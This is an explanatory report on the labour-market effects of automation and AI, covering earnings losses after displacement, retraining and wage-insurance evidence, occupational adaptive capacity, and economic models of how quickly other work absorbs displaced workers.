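Automation at a single firm usually displaces far fewer people than a mass layoff. *What Happens to Workers at Firms that Automate?* (Bessen, Goos and colleagues, 2025) found that workers at Dutch firms lost a total of 9% of one year's earnings over the five years after their employer automated. For someone who earned €40,000 a year, that is €3,600.

The 2020 version of the Dutch study uses data on 35,567 firms between 2000 and 2016. Firms reported what they paid outside specialists for automation, such as self-service checkouts, warehouse systems and automated customer service. The researchers looked for years in which this spending, as a share of the firm's costs, was at least three times its average in other years. They followed people who had worked at these firms for at least three years, and used the timing of the spending jumps to isolate the effect of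 automation.

The 9% is an average over all these workers, including those who kept their jobs. If automation didn't affect nine in ten of them and the other tenth lost their jobs, that tenth would have lost an average of 90% of a year's pay.

Automation made Dutch workers more likely to leave their firm, and they lost income because of days without work rather than lower pay afterwards. In Pennsylvania, most of the loss came from lower pay in later jobs. One possible reason for the difference is that the Dutch workers lost their jobs a few at a time, often in a healthy economy, rather than alongside thousands of others in a recession. An earlier abstract of the Dutch study describes the effects as more gradual than those of mass layoffs.

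Losses were larger for older workers, people with a middle level of education and workers in smaller firms. In the 2020 version, unemployment and other benefits replaced only part of the lost earnings, and older workers became more likely to retire early.

Investment in computers caused no such losses. AI could resemble either computers or automation. The chatbots that Danish employers gave their staff had no measurable effect on earnings or hours, much like the computers in the Dutch study. A chatbot that answers customers in place of support agents is closer to the automated customer service that the Dutch study counted as automation.

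### Forty years of shrinking occupations

In April 2026, Goldman Sachs economists Pierfrancesco Mei and Jessica Rindels published a study of more than 20,000 Americans from two generations, one born in the 1950s and 1960s and the other in the 1980s. They identified the occupations in which technology had reduced employment most in each decade since 1980. They then compared people who lost jobs in those occupations with people who lost jobs in other occupations and people who never lost a job.

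Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman just looked at 40 years of data on the ‘scarring’ effects*, reports that people who lost jobs in shrinking occupations took about a month longer to find work than other people who lost jobs. The drop in their earnings when they found a new job was also more than 3% larger. Over ten years, their real earnings grew nearly 10 percentage points less than those of people who never lost a job, and 5 points less than those of other people who lost jobs.

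If real earnings grew by 20% for someone who never lost a job, they would therefore grow by about 15% for an ordinary laid-off worker and 10% for one laid off from a shrinking occupation. About half of the 10-point gap between the first and last of these workers is the usual earnings loss from a layoff. The other half is associated with the shrinking occupation, mainly because workers laid off from these occupations moved to more routine jobs that required fewer analytical and social skills.

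People who lost jobs in shrinking occupations were unemployed for longer than others who lost jobs, and in a recession this gap grew by about three weeks. Relative to the others, they also became 5 percentage points more likely to lose work again and 5 points more likely to leave the labour force. Those who lost their jobs between the ages of 25 and 35 later had less wealth, largely because they bought homes later, and were less likely to be married.

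The study classifies people by occupation, so it doesn't show that technology caused each job loss. A typist whose employer went bankrupt would count as displaced by technology if typing jobs were disappearing nationally. The study is still useful evidence on what it is like to look for work when demand for one's skills is falling.

The study's ten-year results concern earlier technologies, such as office computers and industrial machinery, because anyone with ten years of earnings after a job loss must have lost the job by about 2016, well before ChatGPT. Press accounts nevertheless presented the study as a finding about AI. Lichtenberg's article opens with a warning for workers displaced by AI. The OECD's *AI-Driven Job Displacement Causes Lasting Socioeconomic Harm in the US* (2026), a machine-written entry in a database of AI incidents, attributes the harm to "AI-driven job loss".

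The study's more hopeful result is that younger, college-educated and urban workers whose occupations shrank lost only about half as much over ten years as other workers in shrinking occupations, because they changed occupation more easily and moved into more analytical work. CNN (2026) reports that Mei and Rindels contrast this with current worries about new graduates. Earlier technology mostly took over routine tasks and made analytical work more valuable. AI can do some of that analytical work, so moving into it may offer less protection.

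### What happens to people who lose jobs to AI

One survey asked 1,000 Americans who had lost a job in the previous five years whether AI was the cause. Those who blamed AI were more likely to have found new work than those who gave other reasons, and they had found it sooner. People in computer occupations, city residents and those who knew a lot about AI were the most likely to blame it.

Workers who lose jobs to AI may find work sooner because more of them are computer specialists, not because losing a job to AI is less harmful than losing one for another reason. Suppose computer specialists take three months on average to find work and everyone else takes six, whatever the cause of the job loss. If computer specialists make up 60% of those who blame AI but 10% of the rest, the average search is 4.2 months for the first group and 5.7 for the second.

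Few dismissed workers see how the decision was made, so someone who follows AI closely may also blame it for an ordinary budget cut. Timing could distort the comparison too, because most job losses that people blame on AI are probably recent. Anyone who lost a job six months ago and already has another must have found it within six months, while people who lost jobs four years ago have had time for much longer searches.

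Official statistics can't show what happens to workers who lose their jobs to new technology, because they don't record whether technology was the cause. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Displaced Workers Summary* (2026) reports that 3.3 million Americans lost jobs they had held for at least three years between 2023 and 2025, which is 746,000 more than in the previous survey, covering 2021 to 2023. Of the 3.3 million, 44% said that their position or shift had been abolished, 33% that their workplace had closed or moved, and 23% that there wasn't enough work. A support agent replaced by a chatbot would probably say that their position had been abolished, but so would someone who lost a job in an ordinary reorganisation.

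By January 2026, 66.1% of these workers had new jobs, about the same as in the previous survey. The share was 73% among those aged 25 to 54 and 57% among those aged 55 to 64. Another 18.3% of all these workers were unemployed, and 15.7% had left the labour force, at least temporarily. *Too fast to adjust* (Levy Yeyati, 2026) uses a benchmark of 8% for the share of displaced workers who leave permanently.

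There was no sign that office workers found it harder than others to get another job. The re-employment rate was 69% for displaced sales and office workers and 65% for managers and professionals, compared with 65% for service workers. These differences are not statistically significant. Unemployment rose to 20.4% among people who had lost professional jobs, but people from the information sector became more likely to have found work. A problem among translators or junior programmers, for example, could easily go unnoticed in data on such broad groups.

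About 49% of people who had lost a full-time job and found another earned at least as much as before, down from 62% in the previous survey. AI may have contributed, but employers were also hiring slowly across the economy, which leaves people who need a job with less choice. The real losses are probably larger than these figures, because the survey compares new pay with pay in the lost job. As Jacobson and colleagues pointed out about the same survey, pay has often started to fall behind before the job ends, and the person might have had a raise by the time of the interview if they had kept the job.

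## Where can displaced workers go, and what helps them get there?

Some displaced workers can move to other jobs at the same firm, if it has vacancies they can fill. The rest have to look elsewhere, and how they fare depends partly on their savings, age, skills and where they live. Training seems to raise the pay of people who get it, but few do. Wage insurance, which tops up the pay of people who take lower-paid jobs, helped older American workers get back to work sooner. Nobody has yet tested either kind of help specifically on people who lost their jobs to AI.

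### Retraining by employers

Firms that use AI retrain staff far more often than they dismiss them. The table gives results from the New York Fed's August 2026 survey of employers in New York and northern New Jersey, reported in *Businesses Are Using AI to Transform Work, Not Cut Jobs* (2026) on the bank's research blog, Liberty Street Economics.

| Response to AI | Service firms that use AI | Manufacturers that use AI |
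|---|---|---|
| Retrained workers | just over a third | more than 20% |
| Hired fewer workers than otherwise | about 15% | a handful |
| Hired more workers | about 13% | none |
| Laid off workers in the past six months | 4% | none |

This retraining rarely prepares people for a different job, since most firms were teaching staff to use AI in the jobs they already had. An accounts clerk who learns to check invoices that AI has processed counts as retrained, even if the firm will need fewer clerks next year. The survey counts firms rather than people, so a firm that trained two employees counts as much as one that trained 200. Layoffs may be rare partly because most firms haven't done much with AI yet. At the median service firm with AI, only 17% of workers used it.

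Layoffs due to AI have become more common among service firms, though from a very low level. The share of service firms using AI rose from 40% in 2025 to 61% in 2026, and the share of those firms that had laid off workers because of it rose from 1% to 4%. As a share of all service firms, those with AI layoffs therefore rose from about 0.4% to 2.4%.

In the 2025 survey, 13% of employers expected AI layoffs in the coming months and nearly half planned to retrain workers, according to *You're much more likely to get retrained than fired due to AI* (Ma, 2025). The later figures for layoffs and retraining are both lower, but they aren't an exact test of those plans, because the plans covered the six months to early 2026 and the 2026 layoff figure covers the six months after that. Many of the firms had also only recently started using AI.

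### Moving staff to other work

IKEA is the best-known case of a company moving staff whose work AI had taken over. Ingka Group, which runs most IKEA stores, introduced a customer service chatbot called Billie in 2021. Over the next two years, Billie handled 47% of customers' queries to call centres, according to Cyprus Mail's *IKEA bets on remote interior design as AI changes sales strategy* (2023). Ingka said it had trained 8,500 call-centre workers as interior design advisers over the same period. When asked whether AI would reduce headcount, an Ingka manager replied, "That's not what we're seeing right now."

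The 8,500 figure is Ingka's own count of people trained, not people who changed jobs. *IKEA Retrains 8,500 Call Center Staff* (Cole, 2026) gives the same number three years later and reports that these workers now handle complex service queries and sell design advice, so some may still be support agents doing the harder part of their old job. We also don't know how many have since left.

It also isn't clear how much new business the advisers bring in. Free Malaysia Today's *IKEA bets on remote interior design, AI as strategy shifts* (2023) put sales through the remote design service at €1.3 billion. Cole reports €1.25 billion for the latest financial year, up from €1.08 billion. If both figures cover the same business, sales are about the same as in 2023. Some of these customers would have bought their kitchens in a store anyway.

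The most recent independent count of redeployment is in the 1933 government report on telephone operators. Their old employer had taken back just under a quarter of them. The group was small and this was during the Great Depression, but government investigators counted where people ended up, which no one has done for IKEA.

### When a firm prefers to move people

Suppose a support agent's job disappears while the sales department of the same firm has a vacancy. The firm can train the agent for it, or dismiss the agent and hire someone else. If both would end up equally productive at the same pay, moving the agent is cheaper when

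cost of training the agent < severance pay + cost of recruiting + cost of training the newcomer + value of the agent's knowledge of the firm

Suppose training the agent for a new job costs the firm $12,000, while laying the agent off and hiring a newcomer costs $17,000: $8,000 in severance, $4,000 in recruiting and $5,000 in training. The firm saves $5,000 by moving the agent, even before counting the value of what the agent knows about its products. Without severance pay, hiring a newcomer costs only $9,000, so the firm would keep the agent only if that knowledge is worth more than $3,000.

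Firms can underestimate how much their employees know. According to *The Work AI Handed Back* (Illingworth, 2026), Ford let go of veteran engineers after handing vehicle quality checks to automated systems. In June 2026 it put 350 experienced engineers, some of them former employees, back on quality work. A Ford executive said the company had mistakenly expected that giving AI its design requirements would produce good results. The engineers presumably also had tacit knowledge beyond those codified requirements.

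A firm's growth matters most for redeployment, because it can't move people into jobs it doesn't have. If a firm no longer needs 13 support agents and its sales department has five vacancies, at most five of them can move to sales, however cheap the training is. Redeployment is therefore easiest at growing firms, which are also the least likely to need layoffs.

Some countries require employers to look for other work for employees before dismissing them. Under section 7 of Sweden's Employment Protection Act, an employer has no valid reason for a dismissal if it could reasonably give the worker another job. The worker must be sufficiently qualified for the job, and the employer doesn't have to create one. Ingka Group has announced that up to 45 human resources and finance service jobs in Älmhult, Sweden, are at risk of redundancy, citing a difficult retail market. Before dismissing any of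 these workers, their employer would have to check whether they could fill any of its vacancies, but the law would do little for them if there were none.

### Who could cope with a move to another employer

Exposure scores don't show how hard it would be for someone to find other work. Manning and Aguirre (2026), in *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?*, built an index of "adaptive capacity" to estimate this for 356 occupations, which cover 95.9% of American workers. It combines four measures:

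- **Savings:** the median wealth of people in the occupation, leaving out homes, businesses and vehicles and subtracting unsecured debt.
- **Age:** the share of workers aged 55 or over, which counts against the occupation because older people usually find it harder to get new jobs.
- **Local job density:** the number of workers per square mile in the areas where people in the occupation work.
- **Transferable skills:** how closely the occupation's skills match those of other occupations, giving more weight to large and growing ones.

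The formula for transferable skills is

T_i = [Σ_j E_j × (1 + g_j) × s_ij] / [Σ_j E_j × (1 + g_j)]

Here E_j is current employment in occupation j, g_j is its projected growth from 2024 to 2034, and s_ij is the similarity between the skills that occupations i and j require, with 1 meaning identical profiles.

Manning and Aguirre calculate how many standard deviations each occupation is from the average on each measure, and reverse the sign for age. They average the four results and rank the occupations. A score of 75 means the occupation's average worker is better placed than 75% of American workers.

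About 37.1 million people work in the quarter of jobs most exposed to AI. Of these, 26.5 million are in occupations with above-median adaptive capacity, and 6.1 million are in occupations in the bottom quarter for adaptive capacity. The table gives examples from the most exposed quarter.

| Occupation | AI exposure | Adaptive capacity | Workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| General office clerks | 50% | 22 | 2.5 million |
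| Secretaries and administrative assistants* | 59% | 14 | 1.7 million |
| Medical secretaries | 62% | 23 | 831,000 |
| Receptionists and information clerks | 58% | 30 | 965,000 |
| Interpreters and translators | 82% | 29 | 53,000 |
| Financial and investment analysts | 50% | 99 | 341,000 |
| Web developers | 64% | 97 | 79,000 |

*Except legal, medical and executive.

Clerks, secretaries and medical secretaries make up more than 80% of the 6.1 million. About 86% of the 6.1 million are women, according to *Measuring US workers’ capacity to adapt to AI-driven job displacement* (Manning, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026). The total depends on the cutoff. Receptionists, translators, tax preparers and insurance claims clerks are just above the bottom quarter, and including them would add 1.3 million people.

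These workers are spread fairly evenly across the country. They make up 3.9% of workers in the average urban area, and between 3.1% and 5.2% in nine out of ten areas. The highest shares are in college towns and state capitals such as Laramie, Wyoming, and Springfield, Illinois, where universities and state governments employ many office staff. Help aimed only at the worst-affected places would therefore miss most of the people who might need it.

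### What the index leaves out

The high scores of many exposed occupations have more to do with savings than with skills. Across occupations, AI exposure has a correlation of 0.59 with savings and 0.23 with transferable skills. Savings let people search for longer without hardship, but there is little evidence that they lead to better-paid jobs. In one study that Manning and Aguirre cite, severance pay worth two months' earnings lengthened job searches without noticeably raising people's next wage. So a financial analyst with a score of 99 may be able to afford unemployment but still have trouble finding a comparable job.

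The scores are also averages for whole occupations. A 23-year-old web developer with student debt gets the same score as a 45-year-old web developer with a paid-off mortgage and large savings. This is a serious limitation if AI mainly affects young people looking for their first job, since few of them have savings or experience to transfer.

A more basic objection is that transferable skills are less useful when AI affects the destination occupations too. Suppose office clerks can become receptionists (skill similarity 0.9) or care assistants (0.5). There are 2 million receptionist jobs and 1 million care jobs, with no change expected in either. The clerks' transferability is then 0.77. If AI halves the number of receptionist jobs, it falls only to 0.70. If care jobs halve too, it returns to 0.77 even though half the jobs open to the clerks have gone, because the formula measures how similar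 the remaining jobs are rather than how many remain.

Manning and colleagues acknowledge that the index is most informative when a worker loses a job while related occupations remain stable. If AI affects a whole group of related occupations at once, the number of available jobs may matter more than workers' personal characteristics. For example, if displaced clerks all moved into child care, work there could become harder to find, even though AI can do little of it.

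The government's latest survey of displaced workers doesn't yet show the disadvantage the index predicts for clerical workers. But the survey groups clerical workers with sales staff, and it would count a secretary who now works part-time in a shop as re-employed.

### What retraining achieves

The Workforce Innovation and Opportunity Act (WIOA) funds most public retraining in the United States, including courses in subjects such as nursing and data analysis. *How Retrainable Are AI-Exposed Workers?* (Hyman, Lahey and colleagues, 2025) uses records from 2012 to 2023 to estimate how much these courses raise the pay of people from occupations exposed to AI.

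The researchers matched each of about 108,000 trainees with a similar person who had only received help looking for a job. Both people in a pair left the programme in the same year and came from the same broad occupational group and the same fifth of occupations by AI exposure. The researchers also matched them as closely as possible on characteristics such as age, sex, education and location. They then compared earnings in the three quarters before and after each person took part.

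Trainees from occupations more exposed to AI earned about $1,470 a quarter more than their matches, in 2010 dollars, or roughly 14%. That gain was about 25% smaller than the gain for trainees from less exposed occupations. Those who trained for occupations with high AI exposure gained only about $1,040 a quarter, 29% less than the average for trainees from more exposed occupations.

In a revised version of the study, with data to 2024, Hyman and colleagues found that gains for workers from exposed occupations rose from about $1,000 a quarter before 2020 to $3,000 in 2022–2024. They attribute the increase mainly to workers moving into less exposed occupations, and only partly to courses that teach skills useful for working with AI.

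The researchers also estimate that 25% to 40% of occupations are "AI retrainable", meaning that trainees from them moved into work that was better paid and more exposed to AI than their matches' work. This is an odd definition of success if AI later takes over the exposed work. Among broad occupational groups, only legal, computing, and arts and media workers moved towards more exposed jobs than their matches did. These workers are a small part of the programme, which more often serves former cashiers, office clerks and customer service staff.

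### How far to trust the estimates

People who get training may be more motivated than those who don't, or caseworkers may pick those most likely to succeed. Trainees and their matches had similar earnings beforehand, which makes such selection less of a concern but doesn't rule it out. The main results cover only people with earnings in every quarter studied, but including the others hardly changed the estimates. Many local offices didn't report occupations, and only 22% of training records included them.

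The gains also leave out what people could have earned while training. Trainees stayed in the programme for one to two quarters longer than their matches. A worker who could have earned $11,000 a quarter, about the average before training, would give up $11,000 to $22,000. With a gain of $1,470 a quarter, recovering that would take about two to four years, and the study follows people for only three quarters. The true cost is probably lower, because some people work while they train and others would not have found a job immediately.

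Most of the gains came in years when employers were short of workers. The same course might help less if AI displaced many people at once and employers had plenty of experienced applicants. Karen Ni, one of the researchers, told the Harvard Gazette in *AI took your job — can retraining help?* that the trainees had lost their jobs for various reasons, such as a regional office closing. They also had lower incomes than many of the professionals now worried about AI. Ni advised against concluding that everyone should take a course.

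Earlier randomised trials are a further reason for caution. According to Jacobs and Canedy's *Did US Worker Retraining Reduce Participant Automation Exposure?* (2026), these trials found no statistically significant improvement in employment or earnings from American training programmes. The trials assigned people to training by chance, so differences in motivation can't explain the results. Hyman and colleagues may have found larger gains because the job market was stronger, training had improved, or their matching didn't remove all the differences between the two groups.

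### Does retraining move people to safer work?

Jacobs and Canedy looked at about 23 million periods of participation in WIOA from program years 2016 to 2023 and found that few people moved to less routine work, which earlier waves of automation were less likely to affect. About 27% returned to the same occupation and 45% to the same industry. These figures mainly describe people who never retrained, because only about 5% of participants received any training. Most got lighter help, such as career advice.

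To measure success, the researchers scored each person's change in circumstances:

score = 0.5 × change in pay − 0.25 × change in routine mental work − 0.25 × change in routine manual work

A score above zero counts as success, so a cashier who moves to another supermarket for higher pay can count as a success without doing less routine work. On this measure, 61% of trainees succeeded, compared with 58% of other participants. More than three-quarters of trainees had higher real pay than before, but only 39% had less routine mental work and 29% less routine manual work. Jacobs and Canedy call this a slight improvement on the 22% among people without training, though the share for mental work is nearly twice as high.

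The training may explain little of trainees' higher pay. They had previously earned about half as much as other participants, and people often enter training after an unusually bad spell, so their earnings would have partly recovered even without it. Missing data are also a bigger problem here than in the study by Hyman and colleagues. The researchers could calculate a score for only about 8% of trainees and fewer than 1% of untrained participants. They weighted these people to resemble all participants, but places that keep good records may also run better programmes.

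The results don't necessarily contradict those of Hyman and colleagues. Training could raise pay considerably for the few who get it, even if the programme as a whole sends most people back to similar work. The trainees' new jobs also fit the finding that gains come from leaving exposed occupations. The most common was truck driver, at 16%, followed by registered nurse and practical nurse, at about 5% each. Language models can't do most of this work, though driverless trucks could eventually threaten truck drivers' jobs.

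Training that involves employers seems to work better. The success rate was 71% for apprenticeships and for courses designed around an employer's needs, compared with 59% for ordinary occupational courses. But employers choose their apprentices, so part of the difference probably reflects who gets in. Apprenticeships made up only about 1% of all training, and people who completed them had usually not moved to less routine work.

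The programme is small compared with the number of people who might need it. It gives out around 200,000 training vouchers a year and costs $500 million, or about $2,500 per voucher. If one in ten of the 6.1 million exposed workers with low adaptive capacity lost their jobs, retraining them all would take about three years' worth of vouchers.

### Wage insurance

Wage insurance pays people part of the difference if their new job pays less than their old one. It helps those for whom a long training course makes little sense, such as a 58-year-old payroll clerk who could start as a hotel receptionist next month but would earn less.

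The United States has offered wage insurance to workers aged 50 or over who lost their jobs to foreign trade. If they took a new job at lower pay, they could receive up to half of the difference for up to two years. Someone who had earned $40,000 and took a job at $32,000 could receive up to $4,000 a year. Workers under 50 did not have this option. They had to take training and received extended unemployment benefits.

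Hyman, Kovak and Leive (2024), in *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers*, used data on 76,500 workers and the age limit to estimate the effect. People who lose their jobs just before and just after turning 50 are very similar, so a sudden difference between them probably comes from the rules. But disability benefits also become easier to get at 50, which leads some people to stop working. The researchers therefore subtracted the difference at age 50 among displaced workers whose applications to the trade programme had failed. For example, if employment rose by 6 percentage points at age 50 among eligible workers and fell by 4 among those whose applications had failed, the estimated effect of wage insurance would be 10 percentage points.

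The actual estimates were between 8 and 17 points over the first two years. The effect faded to zero after four years, but by then eligible workers had earned over $18,000 more in total, not counting the insurance payments. That was about 26% more than the $68,630 earned by those just too young to qualify. The gain came mainly from finding work about three months sooner. Eligible workers were no more likely to change industry, and there was no sign that they settled for worse jobs. The government's savings on unemployment benefits and its extra tax revenue exceeded what it spent on the insurance.

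Some of the early gap could exist because the younger workers, who had to train, were still in class. The researchers' simulations suggest that the results don't depend on this. *Wage Insurance and Labor Market Trajectories* (Hyman, Kovak and colleagues, 2021), an earlier study of Virginia, found that wage insurance and training may have similar long-run effects on employment and earnings. Wage insurance would then mainly help workers reach those outcomes sooner.

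The only randomised trial of wage insurance that Hyman, Kovak and Leive identify had weaker results. In five Canadian cities, workers chosen at random could receive 75% of their loss in pay for two years. The effects were modest, but the trial was small and few people claimed the money, partly because they had to find a full-time job within 26 weeks. In the American programme, more than 40% of eligible workers who found new jobs took longer than that. In a German trial, researchers told older workers about a similar scheme, which required them to apply before starting a new job, but this barely increased the number who used it. The details of the rules seem to matter a great deal.

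The American results apply to people aged about 50 who lost their jobs to trade, and younger workers might respond differently. The programme covered service industries, and its effects did not differ by sex or education, which is encouraging for clerical workers. But a much larger programme could be less effective, because someone who finds work three months sooner may take a job that another unemployed person would otherwise have got.

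## How quickly can other work absorb the displaced?

If AI spreads gradually, other work could probably absorb most displaced workers with only a small rise in unemployment. But millions of people could be looking for work before the jobs they need exist if AI takes over a large share of office work within three or four years. AI has not yet displaced workers on that scale, so these answers come from economic models and depend heavily on their assumptions.

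### How cognitive jobs shrink

Korinek and colleagues simulate the American economy month by month to the start of 2030. In their model, AI directly affects only cognitive occupations, such as management, professional, sales and office jobs, which employ 62% of workers. As AI takes over cognitive tasks, employers need fewer workers in these occupations. They need more in the others, which include construction, transport, cooking and personal care, as the economy grows richer.

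They compare three scenarios, with these assumptions for 2030:

| Assumption | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all human work that AI does or helps with | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Productivity gain on that work | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Part of that work that AI automates | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks for each automated task | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Search discount (explained below) | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.04 |

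Automation removes all the labour from a task, while augmentation removes only some of it, because people buy more of the task's output when it gets cheaper. Korinek and colleagues assume an elasticity of substitution between tasks of 0.5. About half of each gain from augmentation therefore goes into doing more of the same task, and the other half frees labour, as at the translation agency with a demand elasticity of 0.5.

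To a first approximation, the demand for workers in other occupations rises by

(1 − ρ) × ψ × T + (1 − σ) × (1 − ψ) × T × a

Here T is the share of work that AI does or helps with, ψ is the part it automates, ρ is the number of new human tasks per automated task, σ is the elasticity of 0.5, and a is the log productivity gain. In the substantial scenario, a is 0.45, so the two terms come to 6.8% and 0.7%, and other occupations need about 7.4% more workers. The cognitive group is larger than the other occupations, so supplying these workers takes about 4.5% of its jobs. Automation accounts for nine-tenths of that loss.

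### Quits, layoffs and slow wages

Employers in the model rely on attrition first and lay workers off only if that isn't enough. In normal times, 0.63% of cognitive workers quit each month, or about 7% a year. The monthly rate is well below the national quit rate of 2% because Korinek and colleagues base it on movements into and out of unemployment, which leaves out people who go straight from one job to another.

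In the substantial scenario, cognitive employment falls by 3.9% between mid-2026 and 2030. Even if the whole decline happened in one year, ordinary quits would be enough to avoid layoffs. Unemployment would still rise, because people who had quit would find fewer vacancies. In the extreme scenario, cognitive employment falls by 21.5%, mostly after 2027, which is too fast for employers to avoid layoffs through quits alone. People also quit less when jobs are hard to find, so attrition slows when employers most need to reduce staff.

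Employers would keep more people if pay for cognitive work fell at once, but Korinek and colleagues assume that wages close only half of the gap each year. This assumption largely determines whether workers lose pay or jobs. In the extreme scenario, if wages adjusted immediately, cognitive workers would earn 42% less than without AI, but only 2.6% would be unemployed. If wages closed only a tenth of the gap each year, they would earn 3% more, but 24% would be unemployed.

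### The search discount

A displaced office worker can apply for a job as an electrician but is less likely to get it than someone from a similar trade. The search discount measures this disadvantage. At its normal value of 0.17, an unemployed cognitive worker is about a sixth as likely as someone already in the other group to find a job there in a given month.

The figure comes from a government survey covering 2010 to 2019. Among unemployed cognitive workers who found a job, 19% moved to the other group (odds of 0.23). Among unemployed people from the other group who found a job, 11% moved to cognitive work (odds of 0.12). Both odds depend on the search discount and on which group is hiring faster. Multiplying them cancels the difference in hiring, and the square root of the product is 0.17.

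Korinek and colleagues set the discount at 0.08 and 0.04 in the harsher scenarios for two reasons. First, unemployed managers and professionals who find work leave cognitive occupations only 10% of the time, compared with 28% for sales and office workers. A discount fitted to managers and professionals alone would be about 0.09. Second, changing occupation is probably harder when many people try it at once. No data support a value as low as 0.04, because AI has not yet displaced enough people to measure it. The harsher scenarios make one milder assumption, that growing occupations advertise up to half of the extra jobs they need each month, compared with a tenth in the modest scenario.

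### Three scenarios for 2030

The table shows the results at the start of 2030. The labour share is the part of national income that goes to workers.

| | No AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP, compared with no AI | – | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Wages in cognitive occupations, compared with no AI | – | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Wages in other occupations, compared with no AI | – | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
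| Labour share | 60.0% | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Unemployment, cognitive workers | 2.9% | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
| Unemployment, all workers | 3.8% | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

In the extreme scenario, the lost cognitive jobs equal about 13% of the labour force. Unemployment rises by about 8 percentage points, so other occupations have absorbed only about 5 points, a little over a third of the loss. In the substantial scenario, they have absorbed about two-thirds.

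In the extreme scenario, workers as a whole earn almost exactly as much as they would without AI. People in other occupations gain about what cognitive workers lose, and the owners of capital receive the entire increase in GDP. Korinek and colleagues calculate that a transfer of about 9% of GDP, roughly the cost of Social Security and Medicare combined, would make up cognitive workers' losses. No government has made transfers of that size in response to new technology.

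Wages also depend on how easily the economy can add capital, such as data centres. In the extreme scenario, the average wage is 9.7% higher than without AI, but it would be 9.2% lower if the supply of capital responded only a third as strongly to higher returns.

Korinek and colleagues don't present these scenarios as forecasts or attach probabilities to them. The three hardly differ before the end of 2027, so current data can't show which is most accurate. The researchers also surveyed 10,980 American adults about what AI will be able to do and how widely people will use it. The typical answers, which are evidence only of what the public expects, imply results close to the substantial scenario, with GDP 8.6% higher and unemployment of 4.6%.

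The model leaves out several things that could make the transition harder. When laid-off people spend less, others can lose their jobs too, but the model doesn't include this fall in demand. In the model, anyone who changes occupation immediately earns the normal wage in the new one, whereas displaced workers often earn less for years. Korinek and colleagues also leave out recessions, financial crises, politics and rapid progress in robotics, which could threaten the jobs that displaced workers move into.

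The model probably makes the transition look too hard, because new workers in it enter the two groups in proportion to their size, even while one group is shrinking. If young people choose other occupations instead, as women did when telephone exchanges were automated, fewer workers will have to switch later.

The Anthropic Institute, which published the paper, is part of Anthropic, an AI company with an interest in how governments prepare for AI. Some of the model's inputs come from records of how people use Claude. The paper states that its views are the researchers' own. Anyone can change the model's assumptions in an online version.

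### Old firms can cut before new firms hire

An established software company can use AI to answer customers as soon as the tool works. A start-up that uses AI to write a new product still has to test it and find customers before it needs many employees. In *AI and the Two Margins of Work*, Esposito and Zhang (2026) use this delay to explain why job losses can appear before job creation. Both authors work for micro1, a company that recruits experts to help train AI.

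In their model, a firm gives a task to AI when computing and human review together cost less than having a person do it. If having a person do the task costs $30 and reviewing the AI's work takes a fifth as long, the review costs $6, so AI is cheaper if computing costs less than $24.

Esposito and Zhang then simulate a 50% rise in the efficiency of AI computing, along with a 25% cut in part of the effort needed to start a new project. Existing products need less labour as soon as AI improves, but their sales take years to catch up. The table shows how the change in total paid hours depends on how quickly the efficiency gain arrives.

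| Time for the efficiency gain to arrive | Largest fall in paid hours | Years until hours recover |
|---|---|---|
| All at once | 4.58% | 3.1 |
| 2 years | 1.09% | 4.3 |
| 5 years | 0.40% | 6.1 |
| 7 years | 0.23% | 6.9 |
| 10 years | 0.07% | 7.3 |

A gradual productivity gain does less harm because sales and new products have time to grow while AI is still spreading. Even the sudden gain would reduce hours worked by only 0.07% if sales of existing products could grow immediately, but recovery would take about 11 years if those sales could never grow.

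In the main version of Esposito and Zhang's model, total hours after 15 years are about 0.3% higher than at the start, whether the gain was sudden or took seven years. If people respond to higher incomes by taking more leisure than that version assumes, hours are still about 0.5% lower then.

The falls in hours cannot be compared directly with the unemployment rates in the previous model, because wages here adjust immediately. They drop by 9% after the sudden gain, and people choose to work less at the lower pay. If wages adjusted slowly, employers would probably cut more jobs. The size of the efficiency gain is also an assumption.

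### What happened when computers spread

Esposito and Zhang looked for the same sequence in Census data on American firms from 1978 to 1998. Firms that first hired employees in 1978 or later had 45.7 million workers by 1998, or 42.4% of all payroll jobs, while employment at older firms had fallen by 5.7 million. Many of the new jobs lasted. After five years, each year's new firms, including those that had closed, still had about 80% of their initial employment.

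These totals don't show that computers moved work from old firms to new ones. In its first year, a new firm can only add jobs, while older firms can shrink or close for many reasons. Esposito and Zhang therefore compared 84 industries by how exposed their occupations were to automation patents from the 1980s.

By 1982, an industry with exposure one standard deviation above average had lost additional jobs at its older firms equal to 5.0% of its 1978 employment. This estimate is fairly precise, with a standard error of 1.8 points, but 1982 was a recession year, and the recession may have hit some of these industries harder. By 1998, the estimated loss at older firms was 9.4% and the gain at newer firms was 5.9%, but the standard errors were about 7 points each. The evidence is therefore stronger for the early job losses than for the later recovery.

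A similar comparison for AI shows no pattern so far. Esposito and Zhang tracked job gains and losses in 72 industries from late 2022 to early 2026. They compared industries with average exposure to language models to those one standard deviation above average. In the more exposed industries, job gains at new workplaces were higher by 0.2 percentage points of 2019 employment, and job losses at existing workplaces were higher by 1.1 points. Both differences are smaller than their standard errors of about 1.9 points.

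This result is evidence against a sudden 4.6% fall in paid hours, which would probably have been visible in national data. A dip of 0.23% would be too small to tell apart from no effect. Esposito and Zhang cite other studies that found business formation rose by 10% to 20% in industries where AI is most useful to founders or most relevant to the work, but many of those businesses may not have hired anyone yet.

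Official records may also miss new work at first, because founders and freelancers don't appear on payrolls. If new work took one to three years to show up in the records, the 0.23% dip would look like a fall of 0.6% to 1.0%, and the recovery could seem to take almost 12 years instead of 7.

### How much new work appears

Over long periods, reinstatement has been large. Autor and colleagues (2024), cited by Esposito and Zhang, estimate that about 60% of American employment in 2018 was in job titles that did not exist in 1940. But that took 78 years, and the pace over shorter periods is uncertain. By their measure, job titles added in the previous decade rose from 3.8% of work in 1990 to 11.4% in 2000, while Jeffrey Lin found a fall from 8.2% to 4.4%. Both measures depend on when officials add new titles to their lists.

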